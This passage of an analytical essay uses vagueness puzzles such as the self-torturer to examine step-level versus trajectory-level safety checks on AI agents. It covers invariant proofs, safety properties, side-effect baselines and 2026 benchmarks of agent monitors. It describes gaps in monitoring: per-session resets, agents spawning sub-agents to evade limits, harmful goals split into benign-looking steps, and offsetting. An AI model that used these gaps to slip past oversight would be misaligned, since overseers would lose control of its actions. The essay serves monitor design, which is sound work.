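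Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy described a way to detect such differences. Suppose the self-torturer spends a trial period trying the settings in varying order and describing each as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. At one setting she might say "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time, and at the next 4%. No single comparison would reveal this difference, but it is evidence that the higher setting hurts more.

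One objection is that pain is bad because of how it feels, so an increase that the victim can't feel isn't an increase in anything bad. Kagan finds imperceptible pain hard to take seriously, which is why he needs a threshold that the victim can perceive, at least indirectly. Joe Rachiele, commenting on Chappell's post, objected that Quinn's self-torturer can't distinguish neighboring settings by triangulation either, and that she cares only about differences she can detect. Chappell replied that such preferences are unreasonable, since "can't be told apart from" is an intransitive relation and so can't be a guide to how good things are. He also thinks people can be mistaken about their own experiences, as they can about anything else.

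The debate tends to stall here because one side finds unfelt pain absurd, while the other finds it absurd that a thousand painless increases could produce agony.

### A lottery over the dial

Elga's *Against the no-difference argument* (2023) avoids the question of whether unfelt pain exists. In his version, a thousand people each decide whether to raise a hand, and the machine runs at a level equal to the number of raised hands. Level 0 causes no discomfort and level 1,000 is horrible, but the victim can't distinguish consecutive levels. Only the victim's well-being is at stake. According to the *no-difference argument*, raising your hand is permissible because it is guaranteed not to make the victim worse off. Elga points out that this conclusion depends on two claims.

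- *No Threshold*: running the machine at any level is not worse for the victim than running it one level lower.
- *Permissible*: if only one person's well-being is at stake, and an act would not leave that person worse off whatever the facts outside your control turn out to be, then the act is permissible.

He shows that these claims can't both be true, given three further premises.

- *Harm*: if it is permissible to subject a victim to X rather than Y, then X is not worse for the victim than Y. Elga assumes that no promises or special relationships complicate the choice.
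- *Worsen*: a lottery becomes worse if someone replaces one of its outcomes with a much worse one and leaves the chances and the other outcomes alone.
- *Endpoints*: level 1,000 is much worse than level 0.

Elga motivates Worsen by imagining a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of a billion dollars. Nobody would exchange it for a ticket with the same chance of a year of extreme discomfort. The exchange would still be bad if both tickets also offered the same chances of the same other prizes, even prizes so strange that nobody could rank them.

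Now suppose that someone draws one of a thousand tickets at random to decide the level of the machine. There are two possible lotteries.

| Ticket drawn | Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | level 0 | level 1 |
| 2 | level 1 | level 2 |
| … | … | … |
| 999 | level 998 | level 999 |
| 1,000 | level 999 | level 1,000 |

The argument compares the lotteries in two ways:

1. Whichever ticket comes up, lottery B gives the victim a level one higher than lottery A does. If No Threshold is true, the victim is not worse off with B on any ticket.
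2. By Permissible, it is therefore permissible to choose B over A.
3. By Harm, B is not worse for the victim than A.
4. But levels 1 to 999 each have a one-in-a-thousand chance in both lotteries. The only difference is that A has a one-in-a-thousand chance of level 0 where B has the same chance of level 1,000. By Endpoints and Worsen, B is worse than A.

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so No Threshold and Permissible are not both true, and the no-difference argument fails.

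The lottery resembles an earlier "staircase" argument by Zach Barnett, in which many victims are at successive levels of suffering and each moves up by one. The resulting pattern of suffering is the same as if one victim had gone from the bottom to the top and nobody else had moved. Critics have replied that arguments like Barnett's depend on a disputable principle about the well-being of groups. Elga's argument avoids this principle because it has only one victim, and the thousand levels are possible outcomes for that victim.

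The argument also doesn't depend on how reliably people report their pain, on a tolerance principle, or on "exactly as painful as" being transitive. Elga doesn't have to claim that there is a sharp cutoff, because a supervaluationist can accept that No Threshold is false without accepting that any particular level makes the difference.

One could resist the argument by rejecting Worsen and comparing the lotteries ticket by ticket, in which case B never does worse than A. But then replacing a chance of comfort with an equal chance of agony would not be a change for the worse, which is very hard to accept. Rejecting Permissible would be more plausible. A person could hold that turning the dial is wrong even though no notch makes the victim worse off, perhaps because of what the torturers do together. But that also gives up the torturers' excuse.

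Elga deliberately leaves aside people who admit that an act might make a difference but think the chance too small to matter. Nor does his argument directly cover the self-torturer, who gains money at each step. But we can build a similar lottery for her, in which each level comes with the money she would have earned by reaching it. Ticket by ticket, she prefers lottery B, because each ticket pays $10,000 more than in A and feels the same. Yet the two lotteries offer the same chances of the same outcomes, except that B has level 1,000 and $10,000,000 where A has level 0 and nothing, and she would rather have level 0 and nothing. So she prefers each lottery to the other, which makes it harder to claim that her preferences are as sensible as they look.

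### Where the self-torturer should stop

Even if some step is harmful, the self-torturer can't identify it, and she still has to decide when to stop. Quinn's advice, as Asgeirsson describes it, is to choose a stopping point in advance and stick to it. Under the standard theory, a rational person treats each moment as a fresh start and does whatever now seems best. Quinn thinks this ruins the self-torturer, and also people who keep allowing themselves one more cigarette or idle hour. Once the self-torturer has chosen setting 25, she should stop there, even though 26 would feel the same and pay more. Fixing a budget for an AI agent's actions before the run begins applies the same idea.

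It is hard to explain why she should keep to her plan once she reaches setting 25. Michael Bratman answers that she would regret abandoning it. If she ignores her decision to stop at 25, she has little reason to think she will keep any later decision, and she can expect to slide all the way to 1,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman object in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that if setting 26 is still acceptable and she stops there, she ends up with more money and no noticeable extra pain, so it is hard to see what was irrational. They make the same objection to Duncan MacIntosh's proposal that she pick a stopping point at random from a safe range. They concede that a person who really would slide to the end if she abandoned her plan ought to keep it.

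Their own solution relies on what they call *vague projects*, which no particular moment completes. Writing a book is one. A writer who puts down the newspaper on a Sunday afternoon to get back to work could have read one more article and still finished the book. No single hour of writing is necessary, but a writer who always preferred one more article would never finish. They contrast this with buying milk on the way home past seven shops. Someone who has passed six of them has to stop at the seventh, whereas there is no particular moment when the writer has to get back to work.

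Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a pattern of activity can be irrational even though none of the actions in it is, which they call "top-down irrationality". A vague project requires a person to do enough over the whole period, and it permits her to work on the project at particular moments even when she would rather do something else. The self-torturer has two such projects, living a relatively painless life and making a reasonable amount of money. She is rational if she stops at a setting that achieves both. There is no best setting, and she doesn't need a plan. People often stop browsing the web in time to finish a memo without deciding beforehand which minute will be the last.

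This account explains why the same choice can be reasonable once and unreasonable as part of a series. Suppose Barry has chronic back pain, as bad as the pain at some high setting of the device, and researchers offer him $100,000 to take a single injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. It seems clear that he may accept. The self-torturer may have reason to refuse the same trade at the same level of pain, because she will face it again and again. Tenenbaum and Raffman also imagine a self-torturer with amnesia, who believes at every step that his pain comes from an accident and that nobody will repeat the offer. Because he doesn't know about the series, he ends up in agony without having done anything that seems irrational at the time.

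Chappell would say that Barry and the self-torturer both face a trade between goods that come in degrees, and that if the injection is a bad trade at that level of pain, it is a bad trade for Barry too. He denies that anybody merely wants a book to be "sufficiently good", since its quality and how soon it is finished both matter by degrees. This is a reasonable account of pain, but it is less helpful when the risk at each step is the same. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask us to suppose that every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, and that the pleasure of smoking never changes. Every choice is then exactly like the last. The standard theory can recommend smoking every cigarette or none, but it can't recommend smoking a few and then quitting, which seems sensible. Anyone who weighs each step separately has to accept this result or explain it away.

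### Is the puzzle a sorites after all?

Tenenbaum and Raffman need the self-torturer's case to differ from the heap. If the reasoning that leads her to setting 1,000 is an ordinary sorites argument, there is no reason to change the standard theory of rational choice, because most philosophers already think that such arguments contain a false premise. Tenenbaum and Raffman say the cases differ because she is deciding at each step whether a little more pain is worth the money, rather than looking for the last bearable pain.

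Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that a comparison can be vague too. In his simple model, each setting brings 5 units of benefit from money, while the harm from the pain grows by about a third with every setting. Up to setting 10, each move brings more benefit than harm. The move from 10 to 11 adds about 5.8 units of harm, so the self-torturer should stop at 10, and by setting 16 she is worse off than when she started. Real people don't have such exact preferences. For them the turning point is a region of borderline cases between the settings where another move is clearly worthwhile and those where it clearly is not.

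According to Elson, the claim that she always does best by turning the dial is therefore a tolerance principle, and it is false for the usual reasons, though it is vague exactly where it fails. She should stop somewhere in the borderline region, and any setting there will do, since none is definitely better than another. Tenenbaum and Raffman recommend nearly the same thing in practice, but Elson reaches this advice without changing the standard theory.

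Asgeirsson thinks that Elson's charge fails. An ordinary sorites relies on the tolerance principle. Near the middle of the series, the only reason to say that the next collection of grains is not a heap is that the last one was not, and one grain can't matter. The self-torturer has a separate reason for each step. At any setting, even one she has just arrived at with no memory of the others, she can see that the next one feels the same and pays $10,000 more. Asgeirsson argues that denying any of these steps therefore means denying a feature of the case. He also considers Elia Zardini's logic, which restricts chaining much as Cobreros and colleagues do. It blocks the sorites but not Quinn's argument, which doesn't need to carry a conclusion from one step to the next.

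This is a good reply on its own terms, but it is only as strong as the claim that supports each step, that a higher setting which feels the same is no worse. Chappell denies that claim, and the lottery makes it hard to maintain. Elson sets imperceptible steps aside and considers steps that hurt slightly. He concedes that if the increases really are imperceptible, it is hard to see how refusing $10,000 could ever be justified, and that nobody has fully solved that version. So the two disagree partly because they are discussing different machines. If each step hurts a little, Elson's diagnosis is convincing, and it is not strange to turn down $10,000 at a setting where the pain is already terrible. If no step hurts at all, the puzzle is more than a sorites, but it depends on a doubtful claim about pain.

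### A judge that always answers "no worse"

Suppose a judge compares each stage of a series with the one before it and answers "no worse" a thousand times, although everyone agrees that the last stage is much worse than the first. Together, these answers amount to No Threshold. If Harm, Worsen and Endpoints are true, either at least one of the answers is false, or a step can be wrong even though it leaves the victim no worse off than before. In both cases, the answers don't show that it was permissible to go from the first stage to the last.

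The judge may have made one bad mistake and been right the other 999 times, or it may have been wrong every time by a thousandth of the total harm. The record would contain the same thousand answers in both cases, so nobody can fix it by finding the false answer and correcting it.

The judge might instead weigh the harm of each step against its benefits and answer "worth it". Nefsky raised this possibility by imagining that each torturer gains something he can clearly feel. Chappell replies in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) that if the benefit outweighs the extra pain every time, the whole series is worthwhile too. So if the series is plainly not worthwhile, some of the answers were wrong, and the judge should have given the pain more weight. Tenenbaum and Raffman would say that each answer could be right for a single choice and the series still be unacceptable, so weighing each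 step more accurately would not be enough.

They trust a rational person to stop at an acceptable point without a plan, because she knows she is in a series and cares how it ends. A judge that only compares neighboring stages is more like the self-torturer with amnesia. Even by their standards, it should either have a stopping point that somebody chose before the series began or compare each stage with the first.

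## What a step check proves and what a trajectory check proves

A judge needs a count of the steps so far to stop a series at a chosen point, and a record of the first stage to compare it with the latest. A check that receives only the proposed action has neither. The important difference between step-level and trajectory-level checks is therefore the information they keep about earlier steps. People often confuse this with whether a check runs before or after an action takes effect.

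### What a check sees and when it runs

The two can vary independently, as the sales assistant's messages show.

| What the check judges | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One action | A filter reads message 212 and sends or blocks it | A scan of the outbox flags message 212 after the customer has received it |
| A prefix | A filter reads messages 1 to 211 together with the proposed message 212 | A monitor rereads the campaign after each message and can still stop the next one |
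| A whole run | Somebody reviews a complete plan for the month, or proves something about every month the software could produce | An auditor reads the log at the end of the month |

Whether a check can prevent harm depends on when it runs. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studies agents that edit files and run commands. If an agent replaces lines 40 to 52 of a file that has since shifted by one line, it overwrites the wrong code and reports success, so a later check may find no error. The paper's verifier runs before the action and refuses edits that it can't place with confidence. But it checks only the action against the local environment, not whether the edit is a good idea.

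Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that a check should run before each action and take into account the agent's path so far, or prefix. Their rules have four inputs: the agent's identity, its prefix, the proposed action, and a shared record of what the organization's other agents have done. Ordinary access control is a special case that ignores the prefix. It can stop an agent from ever sending email, but if the agent is allowed both to read the customer database and to send email, access control can't stop it from sending email after reading the database. Checking afterwards can't prevent what has already happened, but a company that rents somebody else's agent may get only the logs, and then it can't check any earlier.

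The strongest entry in the table is a proof before the run starts. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes *proof-carrying code*, in which a program comes with a proof that a computer can check before the program runs. Such a proof is difficult to write for an agent because a language model chooses each step as it goes. Proving something about the gate that the agent's actions have to pass through is much easier.

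### When checking each step is enough

A checker can enforce some rules without remembering earlier steps. If the shop forbids messages after ten at night, the checker can detect each violation from a single message, so a run complies exactly when each of its steps does.

Other rules need an *inductive invariant*. *Large Lemma Miners* (2025), a paper on verifying computer hardware, gives the standard definition, which is a condition that is true at the start and stays true after any permitted step from a state where it is true. If the condition also guarantees the desired property, that property holds in every state the system can reach.

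Suppose the shop wants to send a customer at most 30 messages a month. Let c be the number sent so far. The check lets a message through only if c is at most 29, and then adds one to c. The invariant is c ≤ 30, and the proof takes three lines:

1. At the start of the month c = 0, so c ≤ 30.
2. Suppose c ≤ 30 before some step. If the check lets a message through, c was at most 29 and is now at most 30. Otherwise c doesn't change.
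3. Therefore c ≤ 30 after every step, however long the run.

This induction has the same form as the one that seemed to show that 300 messages were harmless, but here line 2 is true because the designer built the check to make it true.

Several recent systems for agents use this proof. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), every action goes through a monitor. A blocked action leaves the system in its current, safe state, and the monitor allows an action only after verifying that the next state is safe. *ToolGate* (2026) attaches a contract to each tool, with conditions on the state before the call and on the result. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies the proof to the whole record. If the record complies with the rules and the system allows another tool call, the longer record also complies.

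One easily missed condition of these proofs is that the check has to cover the state an action produces. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) points out that its theorem depends on testing the state after each approved action, and that judging the old state together with the proposed action would give a weaker guarantee. If the assistant asks to "send the spring offer" and the mailing tool sends three emails, a check that added one to c would be wrong from then on.

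The condition may also be too weak to guarantee that it still holds after the next step. Suppose the assistant can schedule messages, and the mail server later sends them without another check. If 30 messages have gone out and one more is scheduled, c ≤ 30 is true, but the next delivery makes it false. *Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference for Distributed Protocols in TLA+* (2022) calls such a state a *counterexample to induction*. The solution is to prove the stronger condition c + q ≤ 30, where q is the number of messages scheduled but not yet sent. The check allows a new message, immediate or scheduled, only if the sum is at most 29. Delivering a scheduled message adds one to c and subtracts one from q, so the sum stays the same. Since q is never negative, c ≤ 30 follows. Finding the stronger condition is often the hard part of such a proof.

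Even with such a proof, the finished task can be unsafe. Dantas and colleagues find that blocking unsafe actions doesn't by itself ensure that an agent completes its task safely, and that no current system reliably does both at scale.

### Why tolerance is not an invariant

If we replace c ≤ 30 with "this campaign is not pestering", the new condition is true at the start of the month. For it to be an invariant, every message that passes the check must also preserve it. This requirement is the tolerance principle, that one more polite message never turns a campaign that isn't pestering into one that is.

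A proof of preservation has to work in *every* state that satisfies the condition, including the worst one. The message counter passes this test because it rejects messages starting at c = 30, where another message would break the condition. A checker that examines only the wording fails because it approves the same polite message at that limit as it does on the first day.

In ordinary logic, the line-drawing argument implies that some message breaks the condition. The state just before that message is the counterexample to induction, even though nobody can say which state it is. In the logics that keep the tolerance principle, line 2 still holds but line 3 doesn't follow.

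An operator can test a proposed invariant by asking what the check would refuse. If the check approves a certain kind of message in every state, it can preserve only conditions that no number of such messages could break.

### Identical messages and identical evidence

Message 5 and message 250 may be word for word the same. A check that sees only the text has to treat them alike, but one that also counts messages can tell them apart. Adding randomness to the text-only check doesn't help much. If it refused nine messages in ten at random, it would cut 300 messages to about 30, but it would be as likely to refuse the first message of the month as the last.

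Wu and colleagues prove a more general result. Let V₁, …, V_N be everything that a monitor sees over the N parts of a process, such as a series of runs. Suppose that the whole sequence has the same probability distribution when the process is harmful as when it is benign. The monitor's alarms depend only on what it sees, so they have the same distribution in both cases as well. Therefore

probability of an alarm in the harmful process = probability of an alarm in the benign process.

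The monitor's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, however capable the monitor is. To catch 95% of the harmful processes, it would have to raise a false alarm in 95% of the benign ones.

The result doesn't prove that memory solves the problem. Suppose that in one month the assistant sends the same text 300 times to one customer, and in another month it sends the text once to each of 300 customers who asked for it. A monitor that sees the texts but not the addresses can't tell the two months apart, even if it stores every text. Wu and colleagues say that storing the same observations doesn't help, and that the monitor needs evidence from outside them. Here the addresses would be enough, because a count per customer reaches 300 in the first month and only 1 in the second. To prevent harm, the monitor would still have to run this count before the messages go out.

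A monitor that forgets everything between runs doesn't necessarily see identical evidence from harmful and harmless processes. That is a separate assumption. Many harmful processes look different even to a forgetful monitor, for instance when the last email contains the confidential file. If the two processes look only slightly different, the same reasoning gives a weaker limit. The detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by no more than the *total variation distance* between the two distributions of evidence, the largest difference in probability that they assign to any event. If that distance is 0.1, a monitor that catches 95% of the harmful cases must have a false-alarm rate of at least 85%.

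### What a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists have a precise account of which rules a monitor with memory can enforce. It relies on the idea of a *safety property*, a technical term that is narrower than "safety" in ordinary speech. According to Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, a property P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a prefix after which nothing can put things right. In symbols, where σ is a run and σᵢ is its first i steps:

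if σ violates P, then for some i, σᵢ followed by any continuation violates P.

A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point, and later steps can't undo it. "The customer never gets more than 30 messages in a month" is a safety property, and any violation happens at message 31. "Every complaint eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because an answer could still come after any period of silence. Alpern and Schneider call this second kind a *liveness property* and prove that every property is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property.

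Schneider considers monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule, and shows that they can enforce only safety properties. A monitor doesn't know what the program will do next, and the program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a bad prefix in the hope that later steps will fix it. This matters when an agent can reverse harm. Suppose the sales assistant sends a misleading claim and corrects it in the next message. An auditor reading the log might reasonably accept the whole exchange. A monitor has to decide whether to allow the first message before the second exists, and it can't guarantee that the correction will follow.

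Schneider's main example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and blocks all messages in the second. This one bit of memory is enough to stop a data leak that a check on single actions misses. Dhodapkar and Pishori track the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used, and how reversible its actions are, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible states. Kaptein and colleagues think that a short list of such values, including the number of steps and whether a person has given approval, is enough for most rules that organizations care about. The monitor updates the list after each step without rereading the run.

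A check that remembers the prefix, or the right summary of it, can therefore enforce any safety property it can decide, as long as it sees every relevant action and can stop it. Both conditions cause trouble in practice. Schneider notes that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that a rule about sending has to cover them all. A monitor also can't enforce the safety property "every complaint gets an answer within two days", because time keeps passing after the agent is halted. It could enforce "within 20 steps" by halting the agent at step 19, but the customer would still have no answer.

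Some rules can be checked only by comparing runs. Whether the assistant offers older customers worse prices depends on what it offers everyone else, so nobody could tell from one customer's log, even a complete one.

### Which prefix is the first harmful one?

With memory, a check can cover the whole campaign instead of one message, but the word "pestering" is still vague. A safety property needs an identifiable point at which the bad thing happens, and nobody can identify the message that turns a campaign into pestering. Alpern and Schneider concede that "bad things" are not a well-defined concept.

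The problem is worse for a check that runs before each message than for an audit. An auditor can judge a log of 300 messages harmful without saying where the harm began. The check must rule on each prefix of the log in turn, so somebody has to decide which prefix it refuses first.

One solution is to enforce the strictest reasonable cutoff. Schneider points out that a monitor that enforces a rule also enforces every weaker rule it implies. If reasonable cutoffs for pestering run from 15 to 60 messages, a cap of 15 satisfies all of them, as would blocking everything. But the cap also blocks some campaigns of 20 or 30 messages that most people would have accepted.

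Kaptein and colleagues instead let a rule return a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the proposed action violates the policy. That number is meaningful only if about 70% of the actions scored 0.7 are violations, and they list this calibration as the central open problem. Calibration would take many runs with agreed verdicts, which borderline cases lack. An operator could calibrate the number to the share of customers who would call the campaign pestering, which would at least be measurable, but someone would still have to choose whether to stop the agent at 0.3 or at 0.5.

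They also require every rule to give the same answer to the same input, so that an auditor can reproduce each decision. A language model that stops one campaign at message 28 and an identical one at message 41 fails this requirement. So they record the model's verdict as another step in the run and let a fixed rule decide what follows from it. An auditor can then trace the decision, but the model may still give different verdicts on identical campaigns.

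### Harmful compared with what?

A check also needs a reference point, or *baseline*. To measure the marginal harm of message 212, a check compares the customer's situation after the message with their situation just before it. The baseline could instead be their situation at the start of the month, or how the month would have gone if the assistant had done nothing.

Researchers studied these options while trying to stop AI systems from causing side effects. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) gave an agent its usual reward minus a penalty, β × d, where d measures how far the world is from a baseline and β sets the penalty's strength. They tested the baselines in small grid worlds, and each simple choice of baseline produced a different kind of bad behavior.

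- *Starting state.* The agent gets a penalty for any irreversible change since the beginning, including changes it didn't cause. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry person, and the agent takes it off the belt so that nobody eats it. A sales assistant with this baseline would have a reason to stop customers from changing their habits.
- *Inaction.* The agent compares the world with one in which it never acted. This solves the sushi problem but creates another, called *offsetting*. An agent gets a reward for saving a vase from falling off the belt, then puts it back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Similarly, a sales assistant might sell someone a subscription they want and then persuade them to cancel it.
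- *Stepwise inaction.* The agent compares the result of its last action with what would have happened if it had done nothing at that step. It pays for each change only once, so it gains nothing by undoing the change later.

The stepwise baseline moves forward with the agent, as a comparison between neighboring settings does for the self-torturer. That isn't a mistake in itself. If H(t) is the customer's total harm after t steps, then

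(H(1) − H(0)) + (H(2) − H(1)) + … + (H(N) − H(N − 1)) = H(N) − H(0),

so the small differences add up to the whole. In the sales example, they come to the full 3 units. The error is to compare each difference with the detection threshold, find it too small, and throw it away. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe a side-effect penalty with this feature. It charges the agent for each change in its distance from the baseline, and the charges over a run depend only on where the run ends.

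A stepwise check can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, the vase is still intact a moment later. By the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent now did nothing, so the stepwise baseline counts the breakage as normal. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by comparing two simulated futures, one in which the agent puts the vase on the belt and one in which it doesn't, with the agent idle afterwards in both. Similarly, if the assistant signs a customer up for a daily newsletter, no email is sent at that step, and the later emails arrive without any further action. The condition c + q ≤ 30 covers those emails by counting them when the assistant schedules them.

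Naiff and Goel's review shows that these problems were only partly solved. The simulation has to run long enough to include the delayed effects, and nobody can say in general how long that is. Some offsetting is also desirable, since a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again. Doing nothing can also cause harm, since a self-driving car that does nothing in a bend will crash.

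The car is a problem for the invariant proofs too, because they assume that the system stays in the same state when the monitor blocks an action. If the world keeps changing, blocking an action can itself lead to a bad state. Blocking the assistant's thirty-first message is harmless, but blocking the second half of a refund might not be.

### Where a run ends

The message counter protects the customer only if it counts every message the customer gets. Suppose the shop starts a new session every morning, applies the cap of 30 to each session, and sends ten messages a day. The counter never goes above 10, and after 30 days the customer has received 300 messages. The proof is still valid for the counter, but line 1, which sets c to 0 at the start, is false for a customer who received ten messages yesterday.

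The check's safety record returns to the same starting value whenever a new run begins, which Wu and colleagues call *per-trajectory reset*. They find it in every defense of this kind they know of and regard it as a consequence of the design, since a check that starts fresh each time is easier to analyze. Their own system keeps a record across runs.

To limit pestering, it makes sense to count messages per customer, since the customer is the one being pestered. Even then, a monthly cap also resets at the start of each calendar month, so the assistant could send a customer 30 messages on January 31 and 30 more on February 1 without breaking it. A rolling 30-day window would prevent this.

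Several agents can also write to the same customer, who may get 90 messages if the sales, support and billing agents each have a cap of 30. Delegation creates the same gap. Naiff and Goel report that an agent can evade some limits on its own power by creating a sub-agent, because the limits measure only what the first agent can do. Kaptein and colleagues leave open how much of a sub-agent's record should pass back to the delegating agent, but they want it to include at least the most sensitive data the sub-agent touched. For the message cap, it would also have to include every message the sub-agent sent.

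Kaptein and colleagues propose a shared record for the whole organization. They describe a bank with an advisory agent and a trading agent that must not share information about pending deals. Each agent can stay within its own permissions while information passes between them, and only a record covering both agents will show this. Even with a shared record, if two agents read c = 29 at the same moment and each sends a message, the customer ends up with 31 messages. Their system lets copies of the record disagree briefly, and they acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents act at once. Making every agent wait for an up-to-date count would prevent this but slow the agents down.

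A record shared within one company doesn't include what other companies do. Ten shops can each send a customer 30 messages and stay within their own caps, but the customer receives 300. The customer's email provider could count all 300, but no single shop has the records to do so.

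## Experiments comparing step judgments with judgments of whole runs

A language model that reads every earlier step may still miss a harmful pattern, or find one in a harmless run. In 2026, several teams measured how much reading the earlier steps helps.

### One step, three steps or a running record

Dhodapkar and Pishori made the most direct comparison. They had Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, carry out 40 simulated tasks five to ten times each, for a total of 357 runs averaging 8.3 steps. They fitted a monitor to 285 of the runs and tested it on the other 72, of which 38 contained a violation and 34 did not. The table gives their results and the number of runs behind each percentage.

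| Monitor | What it used | Violations caught (of 38) | False alarms (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | The current action | 17 (44.7%) | 19 (55.9%) |
| Model as judge | The current action | 20 (52.6%) | 13 (38.2%) |
| Model as judge | A window of three recent actions | 22 (57.9%) | 16 (47.1%) |
| Cumulative monitor | The kind of task, and a running record of data, tools and reversibility | 36 (94.7%) | 4 (11.8%) |

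The judge was Claude Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. Showing it three recent actions added two catches and three false alarms, which is almost no difference in a test of 72 runs. The cumulative monitor's lead is too large to be luck, since the low end of its 95% confidence interval, 83%, is above the high end of the better judge's, 72%.

There are other explanations for the monitor's lead, though. Fixed rules produced 85% of the step labels, Haiku supplied the rest, and the monitor classifies steps in the same way. A run counts as a violation once the agent has accessed sensitive data and done something irreversible over the network. So the monitor was predicting when its own record would reach a certain value, while the judges had to decide whether an action was a safety violation. Since the labels don't take an email's content into account, a judge that rightly approved a careful email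 would be marked wrong. Dhodapkar and Pishori concede that this may have inflated the number of violations in communication tasks.

The kind of task also nearly determines the label. All 100 research and communication runs contained a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 2 of the 67 debugging runs and 4 of the 90 system administration runs did. A rule that flagged every run in the first two groups, whatever the agent did, would catch 180 of 186 violations (96.8%) and raise false alarms on 20 of 171 safe runs (11.7%), almost exactly the monitor's scores. The monitor may also use information from the agent's actions, but these results can't show whether it does. A better test would include similar numbers of safe and unsafe runs of the same task.

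In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the same material. It compresses the run so far into a fixed-size record and estimates whether the next action is hazardous and whether the run is heading toward a hazard. On held-out SafetyDrift runs, it caught 96.3% of the unsafe ones with a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. The test probably included only 27 safe and 27 unsafe runs, since all its percentages are multiples of 1/27. Two people reviewed the step labels, so the result depends less on the original rules. But the network also reads the task instruction, so it too could learn which kinds of task end badly. With the same alarm thresholds, the false-alarm rate on three other collections of runs was between 9.8% and 29.4%.

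On one of the other collections, a version of the network without memory flagged every unsafe run and 73.7% of the safe ones, while the full version flagged 77.2% of the unsafe runs and 9.8% of the safe ones. Memory made this guard less quick to flag runs, whereas the three-action window in SafetyDrift did not have that effect on Haiku. How a judge has learned to use the history seems to matter at least as much as having it.

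### Guards on single steps and on everything together

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,653 cases in which each instruction looks like routine computer work, but the instructions together serve a harmful goal. Four guard models, which are classifiers that flag unsafe text, flagged between 0.9% and 4.1% of the cases when given only the first instruction. When given all the instructions, the best guard flagged 27.0% and the other three flagged between 15% and 17%.

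Every case in this test is harmful, so it gives no false-alarm rate, and a guard that was just more likely to flag longer texts would have improved in the same way. The first steps were also not always harmless. Feng and colleagues told a second model the harmful goal and had it review what one agent model did in three software frameworks. The second model found harm in 23% to 34% of the runs after the first instruction, and in 45% to 68% after the third.

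A guard that judges single steps well may not judge whole runs well. Zheng and colleagues tested the same guards on three collections of complete runs and two of single actions. AgentDoG, which its developers trained on complete runs, was right about 74.1% of runs but only 52.5% of actions. TS-Guard, which checks individual tool calls, was right about 71.5% of runs and 84.0% of actions. Their own model, StepGuard, was right about 83.0% of runs and 84.8% of actions. The two kinds of test use different material, so the scores don't show which judgment is harder. The guards could see the earlier steps when they judged an action, so the tests don't measure how well a guard judges an action on its own.

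Zheng and colleagues found that adding labels for intermediate steps to StepGuard's training raised its accuracy on complete runs from 80.4% to 83.8%. They also used the guard to supervise a working agent. On a test with deliberately harmful requests, it cut the agent's score for malicious behavior from 22.8 to 3.4, but the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

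### Naming the step that went wrong

A judge may correctly flag a run as unsafe without identifying why. In ATBench, Li and colleagues' collection of 1,000 runs, some risks enter a run early and take effect several turns later. The best judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, caught 87.1% of the unsafe runs, and 68.5% of the runs it flagged were in fact unsafe. But it identified where the risk came from in only 33.6% of the unsafe runs, and how the agent had failed in 13.5%. How an agent failed is partly subjective, since human annotators agreed with each other on it only 67.3% of the time. Psychological and emotional harm, which is roughly what a pestered customer suffers, was especially hard to recognize, and four judges named it correctly in between 0% and 16% of the runs where it occurred.

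*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) asked judges first whether a run was risky, and then which steps were risky and which of twelve kinds of mistake each one was. Its 596 runs average 24 steps and involve no attacker. The agent makes its own mistakes, such as submitting a transfer without confirming the recipient's account. Wang and colleagues scored the answers out of 100 and accepted any step within three of the right one.

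| | Risky or safe? | Which steps? | Which steps, and what kind of mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.3 | 58.2 | 36.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 36.7 |
| People | 91.0 | 89.6 | 73.2 |

No model scored higher than 36.7 in the last column of this comparison. Much of that shortfall comes from classifying the mistake, because the same models did much better when they only had to find it. But the scoring is lenient about position, since a guess covers seven consecutive steps, or 29% of an average run.

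The models also did worse when they judged unfinished runs. Wang and colleagues cut each unsafe run off just after its first risky action and mixed the pieces with 400 pieces of safe runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 80.3 to 64.4, mostly because it called unsafe pieces safe, even though each of those pieces included the full history up to and including the risky action.

All this assumes there is a step to find. In HINTBench there always is one, because Wang and colleagues made most of the risky runs by inserting one to three mistakes into safe ones. They also discarded 331 of 1,147 candidate runs because three annotators disagreed about whether to accept them. Some of those were probably just badly written, but this procedure would also remove borderline cases. Since people found the steps quite reliably, the models' low scores come from a weakness in the models rather than from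 vagueness.

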